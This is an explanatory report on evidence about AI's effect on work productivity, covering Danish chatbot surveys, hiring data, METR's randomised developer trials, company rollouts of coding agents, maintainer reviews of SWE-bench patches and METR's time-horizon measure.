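All the numbers in this table are invented to help explain the gap between the two studies. They describe an office of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total, and a chatbot that cuts the time needed for writing by 40%.

| Step | Invented assumption | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| The whole job is writing | Everyone writes all week with the chatbot | 1,600 |
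| Few hours are exposed | Writing takes up a quarter of the week | 400 |
| People use it for only part of the work | Half the staff use it, each for half of their writing | 100 |
| AI creates new work | Checking and correcting take back a fifth of the saving | 80 |
| Not all saved time becomes output | Half of the remaining time produces something useful | 40 |

The final saving is 40 hours out of 4,000, or 1%, even though the chatbot is just as good in the last row as in the first. An experiment that tests only the writing would correctly measure a 40% saving, while a study of the whole office would correctly measure 1%.

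The Danish savings also shrink when averaged over more workers. Users saved 3% of their hours, but only about 60% of respondents had ever used a chatbot at work, so the average saving across all respondents was about 1.8%. The surveyed occupations account for about a fifth of all hours worked in Denmark. If nobody in other occupations saved any time, the saving for the whole country would be less than 0.4%, before subtracting time spent on any new work.

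The support workers lost little at the first two steps, because they spent nearly the whole shift in chats and saw the suggestions on their screens as they worked. Most jobs are more varied. In Rogelberg (2026), *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Humlum says that "many tasks are not as easy as just typing into ChatGPT", and that experts bring years of experience to them.

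AI use at work is still partial in 2026. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks. The share of people doing a task who used AI for it ranged from 25% for keeping records to 57% for designing software or computer systems. AI did most or all of the task for 10% of the people who designed software or systems, and for fewer than 7% of the people who did each of the other nine tasks.

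AI also creates work. In Denmark, 8% of chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative on AI had entirely new tasks because of it, and the share was roughly twice as high among those whose employers had taken some initiative. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, one in ten had extra work because of AI, largely from dealing with their students' use of it. In the American survey, roughly one in six tasks done with AI's help took longer than before. But checking is often light, since workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits.

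There is less evidence on the last step. Among Danish users who saved time, 85% spent at least some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. So most of the saved time went into work, but nobody measured how much that work was worth. In the survey, an hour spent answering more customers and an hour spent on a report nobody reads both count as work, though only the first adds to output.

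### Employers and hiring in 2026

Executives report a similar pattern. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Humlum and Vestergaard report that the survey found wide adoption of generative AI but limited perceived effects on employment or revenue per worker. This is good evidence against large effects by the time of the survey, but weaker evidence against small ones, because an executive would struggle to notice a 1% gain among the usual changes in sales and staffing.

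Some work has nevertheless moved from people to AI. In Epoch AI's survey, 20% of workers said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents. A colleague who lost one task may have gained another, so the 20% figure is not a count of workers who have replaced a colleague. But contractors could lose income this way without being counted in layoffs.

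Hiring of young people is the most worrying part of the labour data. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that US employment of workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in several Danish occupations, but the share of young workers had not fallen faster in workplaces that had encouraged chatbot use.

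Their estimate allows for an extra fall of at most 0.33 percentage points in the roughly 43% of workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots, or at most 0.14 points across all workplaces. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, from a share of roughly 8%, so on this estimate chatbot adoption explains less than a quarter of it. Frank and colleagues give another reason for doubt in a 2026 paper, *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*, whose title is its main finding.

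Earnings data suggest a more favourable effect. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that workers in highly exposed occupations earned more after ChatGPT's release (*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*). AI may have made these workers more valuable. But an occupation's average pay also rises when employers stop hiring juniors, who earn the least, so higher average earnings don't rule out harm to young people.

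The largest recent estimate of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI and is backed by large companies and philanthropies (The Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports the groups' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The groups attribute the gap to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

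The 700,000 is an actual decline. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that would exist if the old trend had continued, so that part of the estimate depends on whether the trend would have continued without AI. White-collar hiring might have slowed anyway, for example because interest rates had risen sharply or because firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI started the decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, and few firms had reorganised work around it. AI could still have prolonged the decline as the tools improved. Employers may also have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, a possibility that Humlum and Vestergaard raise for Denmark. In that case hiring would have fallen before AI could do the work, and comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could miss the effect entirely.

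To tell these explanations apart in the United States, researchers would need to know, as the Danish researchers did, which employers had adopted AI and what they had used it for. The gap between total employment and its old trend is the same size whichever explanation is right.

### Older tools and early adoption

Forecasters who expect large effects can reply that most of this evidence is about old tools. The customer-support study tested a system built on GPT-3, and the Danish records end in December 2024. At that time, workers mostly used chatbots to answer questions or draft text, and AI agents came into wider use later.

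The age of the tools can't be the main reason for the small Danish effect. The support workers' output rose by 15% with a much weaker model than the Danes had four years later, when they saved 3% of their time. The larger gain came from a tool that fitted the job and covered most of the working day. A better model would help the Danes mainly by being useful for more of their work.

The reply is stronger on early adoption. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, and see the benefits only later. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks in the Danish survey consisted of fitting chatbots into existing work. Much of that effort should end once the systems are in place, but checking AI output will be necessary for as long as the AI makes mistakes that matter.

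But people can use a J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing result if they don't say when the benefits should arrive. Danish workers who had started using ChatGPT by late 2023 had seen no gain in earnings a year later, and the effect on users as a whole was not growing by the end of 2024. This period is too short to refute the J-curve, since reorganising a firm can take years, but the results don't support it either.

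Epoch AI's results from July 2026 give the forecasters some support. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% where it did most or all of it. If better agents can take over whole tasks, time savings may become more common. But people probably hand over a whole task mainly when AI is already good at it, so savings might be less common if AI took over the tasks they still do themselves. About one in six tasks took longer, whether AI did part of the work or most of it.

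The missing white-collar jobs would be stronger support if AI turned out to be the cause, but the estimate can't yet establish that. The executives' answers suggest the opposite.

The forecasters' best argument may be that improvements at several steps in the invented office multiply together. If AI could help with half of the office's work instead of a quarter, and people used it for half of that work instead of a quarter, the overall gain would rise from 1% to 4%, with the tool still cutting the time for each task by 40%. A small average effect in 2024 is therefore compatible with a much larger one a few years later, provided people hand over more of their work.

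## The 2025 developer slowdown trial and its sequels

Language models do very well on programming tests, and programmers adopted AI tools early, so programming is a good place to check whether high scores lead to faster work. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet believed AI had made them faster.

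METR repeated the trial with newer tools and found signs of a speed-up, but so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR considers the estimate unreliable. Larger studies have found that AI increases the amount of code people write but has much smaller effects on finished software.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split longer ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developers then forecast how long each task would take with and without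 AI. After that, the researchers randomly assigned 136 tasks to allow AI and 110 to forbid it.

On the AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They mainly ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

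The researchers randomised tasks rather than developers, so each developer worked both with and without AI, which makes differences in skill between developers matter less. They also fixed the tasks in advance. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

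The researchers estimated the effect with the model

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The model includes the forecast because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, and the others to take 106. Comparing raw averages would have shown a 34% slowdown.

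The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The true effect could have been very small, but a large speed-up on these tasks would be hard to reconcile with the data.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy. The experts knew how the trial worked and how much experience the developers had.

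| Who made the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before their tasks | 24% shorter |
| The developers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI affected the time they took, and experience barely corrected this mistake. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never finds out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it.

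Some developers said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have been giving up some speed for easier work, which would be a real benefit, but they thought AI was making them faster.

### Why the developers were slower

Developers could choose not to use AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had judged correctly when it would help and cared only about speed, access to AI could not have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including developers' overconfidence in the tools.

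The other four concern how well the tools suited the work. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them more on tasks where they rated themselves as experts. It could help a great deal with unfamiliar tasks. One developer, using a feature of their version-control software for the first time, thought that AI had saved three hours. The projects were also large and complex, and in big files the agent sometimes edited code unrelated to the request. Much of what the developers knew was not written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work.

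Finally, the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings of AI-allowed tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

The researchers found evidence against six explanations of the slowdown, most of which would have undermined the result. Developers rarely cheated, using AI in 3 of the 54 recordings where the rules forbade it. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished every task they had committed to, so abandoned tasks don't explain the result. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports.

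The evidence on the remaining nine was mixed or missing. For example, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If the extra code was useful, they got more done in the longer time. But the difference was not statistically significant, and developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others. All these subgroup comparisons are only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test so many.

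### How good scores and slow work fit together

The models in the trial already had impressive scores on software benchmarks. One possible explanation for the slowdown despite these scores is that benchmarks, which use tidy tasks and automatic grading, overstate what models can do in practice. In the trial, the work usually had to satisfy another developer with high standards. In preliminary tests on tasks from some of the same projects, Becker and colleagues found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many such solutions would pass an automatic test of whether the code works, but a maintainer would send them back.

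The models may also have been capable of more than the developers got out of them. People using Cursor rarely had a model write more than a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Models often do better when they produce much more text, or make many attempts and pick the best, so the same models might have saved time in a different set-up.

The scores and the trial also measure different things. A benchmark measures whether a model can do a task, while the trial measured whether the model helps someone who can already do it well. As an invented example, suppose that trying AI on a task takes 20 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If it works, tidying up the result takes another 20 minutes, and if it fails, the developer starts again without it. An expert who needs 60 minutes alone saves time on average only if AI works on more than half of attempts. A newcomer who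 needs 120 minutes alone saves time if it works on more than a fifth. With a success rate of 40%, AI makes the expert 7% slower and the newcomer 17% faster. The same model, with the same benchmark score, can therefore slow some people down and speed others up.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only sixteen developers. The confidence interval treats their 246 tasks as separate pieces of evidence, which is reasonable for estimating the effect on these developers. But if AI's effect varies a lot from person to person, the effect on developers in general is less certain than the interval suggests. The sample was also deliberately unusual, and Becker and colleagues do not claim that it represents most software work.

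A more common objection is that the developers were inexperienced with the tools. Nearly all of them had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Prior Cursor use made little difference to the slowdown, which also did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. That could mean the tools take a long time to master, but this is only one person, who may also have become slower at working without AI.

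One participant's published account describes some of what went wrong. This developer had maintained a million-line project since 2012 and had hardly used coding agents because their employer restricted outside AI tools. They did 19 tasks on weekends, nine of them with AI. The agent kept ignoring the project's conventions for writing tests, although neighbouring folders had plenty of examples. It also tended to write code from an outdated memory of web standards instead of following the current text. One AI-allowed task took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, though the developer noted that estimates were wrong in both directions with and without AI. They found that AI made repetitive work more engaging but not faster. They doubted that their inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown, because the agent was easy to learn.

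A different participant held back some tasks from the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also found large, open-ended work hard to fit into the trial, although AI might have helped more with it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were smaller than usual, but small, well-defined tasks suit both experts and AI, so the direction of that bias is unclear. Leaving out tasks because AI would help with them creates a clearer bias, since it makes AI look less useful.

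The objection that developers were paid by the hour is weaker. Hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly, but it did so whether or not they could use AI.

### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as more open-source developers were turning to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

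| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's estimates are consistent with AI having made no difference. The change since the first trial is stronger evidence. If the estimates for the first trial and for the returning developers were independent, a gap as large as the one between +19% and −18% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But only some of the original developers returned, and AI may have suited them better than the others.

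The larger problem is that the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Measuring AI's effect requires developers to do some tasks without it. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks they thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

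Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. The whole list would take 20 hours without AI and 14 with it, a saving of 30%. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of 19%. If they hold back all four, it measures no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

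A reanalysis of METR's data supports this account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and a 12% speed-up on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, the tasks they hold back will tend to have larger gains.

METR (2026) lists further problems. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

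METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Its view also relies on conversations with developers, and the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about how much AI speeds them up. Their refusal to take part is somewhat better evidence, since they gave up paid work to avoid working without AI. But they might also have refused if AI made their work more pleasant without making it faster.

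The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that AI slows experienced programmers down today. It was never evidence about most programmers, because few of them work mainly on huge projects they have known for years. It is still good evidence that a tool can slow its users down even when its benchmark scores are impressive and the users are satisfied and confident. Forecasters who infer a speed-up from scores and enthusiasm also need to measure how long the work takes with and without the tool.

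### What programmers report about themselves

Trials are expensive, and people's reluctance to work without AI makes them harder to run, so between February and April 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

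Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken a day. The work goes eight times faster, but the researcher might not have made the chart at all without AI, and it may add little to the project. The gain in value is closer to what economic forecasts need, but it is harder for people to judge.

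The answers are weak evidence of either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That estimate could be right, since they were different people doing different work from the developers in the first trial. But those developers made the same kind of judgment at around that time, and they thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

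METR has also tried a cheaper measure, based on records of people's work with AI. It had a language model review 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff from January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results. METR then compared those estimates with the time the staff had spent. By these estimates, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person.

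METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain. The sessions cover only work that people chose to do with AI, so the gain across a whole job would probably be smaller. Much of the work was also optional. In a small sample from one employee, tasks they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

However, the records also suggest that the trials could understate the gain. The employee with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. The first trial timed each task separately, so it was poorly suited to detecting a gain from doing several at once.

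### Trials and rollouts that found gains

Other experiments have found that AI makes programmers faster. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote a very basic web server 56% faster than those without it. But that task needs no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data.

Trials inside companies are more realistic. Cui and colleagues randomly gave an AI assistant to some of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that it increased completed tasks by 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gains went mostly to junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. This difference fits METR's result better than the 26% figure does, and resembles the pattern among customer support staff.

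*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites smaller gains from access to Copilot at two of the companies, with 12.9–21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% more at Accenture. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for others to review. Counting pull requests is less reliable than timing fixed tasks, but the company trials had about 300 times as many participants as METR's first trial.

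Both trials tested early assistants. The largest single-company study of newer agents is *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). It followed engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026, after the company had made Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI more widely available. Engineers who started using the agents early had about 24% more pull requests accepted than a statistical model predicted from the output of engineers who did not use them. The gain did not clearly fade over the four months.

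Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so early users may have differed from the rest in ways the model missed. When the researchers pretended that the rollout had started three months earlier, they found no effect, which is reassuring. But that check cannot rule out that early users began busier projects in January. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

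### More code, but little more software

A real increase in pull requests does not necessarily mean an increase in useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

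Demirer and colleagues explain this with a bottleneck: people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The paper's own model has several stages, but the same logic applies to each of them. AI could still loosen the limit by taking over more of the reviewing.

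App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the stores studied, but total use of new apps has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck inside companies. It used records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, and estimated that agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the lines of code by 30%. The number of programming tasks that the firms finished and put into use did not rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, though a gain near that size would still be worth a lot to a software company. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The records end in March 2026, so they include little experience with the newest agents.

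AI may also have drawbacks that researchers miss at first if they measure only time and output. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers did a coding exercise and then took a test of their understanding. Those who had used AI scored lower, except when they had asked it for explanations instead of having it do the work. If this happens on the job, some of the time saved writing code will be lost later, when somebody has to fix code they do not understand.

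Later in 2026, a randomised trial tested coding agents with researchers instead of professional programmers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, and compared them with a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more projects involving data but did not submit or post more papers.

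Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. The contrast between the groups was also weak because the control group could use other AI tools. For data analysis, 42% of the researchers with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group.

The same study shows why random assignment matters. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own before the trial produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. The early adopters may have been more productive people to begin with, but without the trial, a reader could easily have attributed the whole difference to the agents.

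## Software tests and real software work: SWE-bench and METR's time horizon

When METR ran its first developer trial in early 2025, the best models could already resolve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming drawn from real software projects. To check whether such scores carry over to practice, METR later showed AI-written code to people who maintain some of those projects, and they would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. A forecaster who expects a model that scores 50% to do about half of such work could therefore overestimate what it can do.

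METR also publishes its own measure, the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart of rising horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports that conclusion depends largely on how closely METR's tasks resemble the work those people do.

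### How SWE-bench Verified grades a code change

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues (bug reports or requests) from 12 open-source projects. Human developers have already resolved each issue. The AI agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

A program grades the patch by running tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything. A model's score is the share of issues for which its patch passes both kinds of test.

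"Verified" means that people screened the problems, partly to remove tests that would reject a valid fix. It is harder to prevent tests from accepting a bad fix, because a test covers only the behaviour its writer thought of. A patch can pass every test and still break something else. The tests also don't measure how easy the code is to read. In a real project, a maintainer reads each patch before merging it into the official code, and maintainers care about readability because they will have to work with that code for years.

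### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept such patches. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the automatic tests. METR included those 31 to see whether good patches were failing the tests, and found this on only one of the 27 issues those patches covered.

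METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They could accept it or request changes, as they would in real life, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests because it had not set the agents up to write any.

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so they will reject some good patches whoever wrote them. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. This assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch whether an AI or a human wrote it, which seems reasonable, since they saw both kinds in the same form.

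On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues. The share that maintainers would have merged was 24 percentage points lower with the adjustment and 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would therefore have rejected a little under half of the passing patches, or about six in ten without the adjustment.

The reviewers often objected that the code was poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches broke other parts of the project, and some did not fix the reported problem at all, although they had passed tests written to check for that fix.

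The maintainers' objections changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many of its patches had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. That is progress, since poor style is easier to fix than code that doesn't work, but the higher score did not mean nine more finished jobs. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

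The most important caveat is that the agents had only one attempt at each patch. A human developer usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again, and an agent could probably fix many of the quality problems if they were pointed out. METR says it isn't claiming that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The study is good evidence that the score overstates what agents could finish unattended in 2024 and 2025. It is much weaker evidence about agents whose users review patches and send them back, as many programmers do. The models are also more than a year old.

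If the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate stayed the same size as models improved, forecasters could subtract it. METR estimated that the acceptance rate was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were state of the art when released, and on scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. The study therefore found a large gap but did not establish that it was widening. METR suspects that similar gaps affect other benchmarks, including versions of GDPval.

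METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, using 18 tasks from projects in its developer trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the human-written tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to merge. They estimated that the passing code would need another 20–30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task.

That result looks much worse than the one from March 2026, but the tasks were harder. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR also used its own staff as reviewers and tested only one model. The estimate of the remaining work may be more useful than the score of zero. An agent that leaves a third of the work undone could still save a developer time, as long as finding what is missing doesn't take longer than the agent saved.

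### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 60% doesn't measure how hard the solved problems were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks on which the model has a predicted success rate of 50%.

The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation gets from these tasks to a horizon. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt every task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write the curve is

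p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵏ

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the right-hand side is 1, so p is 50%.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of forum comments, gives METR's original results for GPT-5: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two numbers are enough to recover the curve. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (137/25)ᵏ, which gives k ≈ 0.815. The curve then predicts success on tasks of any length.

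| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. GPT-5 should therefore complete some tasks that would take a person a week, and fail a third of those that would take an hour.

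The 50% is also an average over different tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could safely delegate the first third if they could tell these groups apart in advance, but would otherwise have to check everything.

### What the horizon does not mean

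Thomas Kwa, who helped write the original paper, listed common misreadings of the time horizon in a January 2026 note for METR. The horizon measures how much human work an AI can replace, but people often take it to mean how long the AI can work alone. When the AI succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person.

Firms can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon, and thinking they can is a more consequential mistake. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are costly and hard to spot. If GPT-5's curve held at that level, the longest task it could do with 98% reliability would take a person just over a minute. That figure shows how much the required success rate matters, but it isn't a reliable estimate, because METR has too few tasks to check the curve so far from its middle. Kwa thinks measuring a 99% horizon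 would take around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of faults. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't halve the human work either. A more capable agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each may take a person longer to fix.

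Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual computer tasks. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but it is still risky to apply a software horizon to office work in general. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

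METR's tasks are self-contained and require little context, so that people who have never seen them can attempt them fairly. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project could be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues tried a handful of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio were typical, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's time.

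The sample is far too small to give a conversion rate. But it helps explain how experienced developers could be slower with AI in METR's trial even though the best models then had horizons of about an hour. Most of those developers' tasks would have taken an outsider much longer.

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in two other ways. None involves a conversation with another person, so it isn't clear whether a model with a horizon of several months could replace an employee who meets a manager every week, or only one who works entirely alone. The tasks also need automatic grading, which makes them similar to the exercises that developers use to train models. Kwa says that to avoid overstating real performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the laboratories do, which is hard.

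### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This holds well on average across METR's tasks, but it can fail elsewhere. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, and Kwa does not know why there was no correlation.

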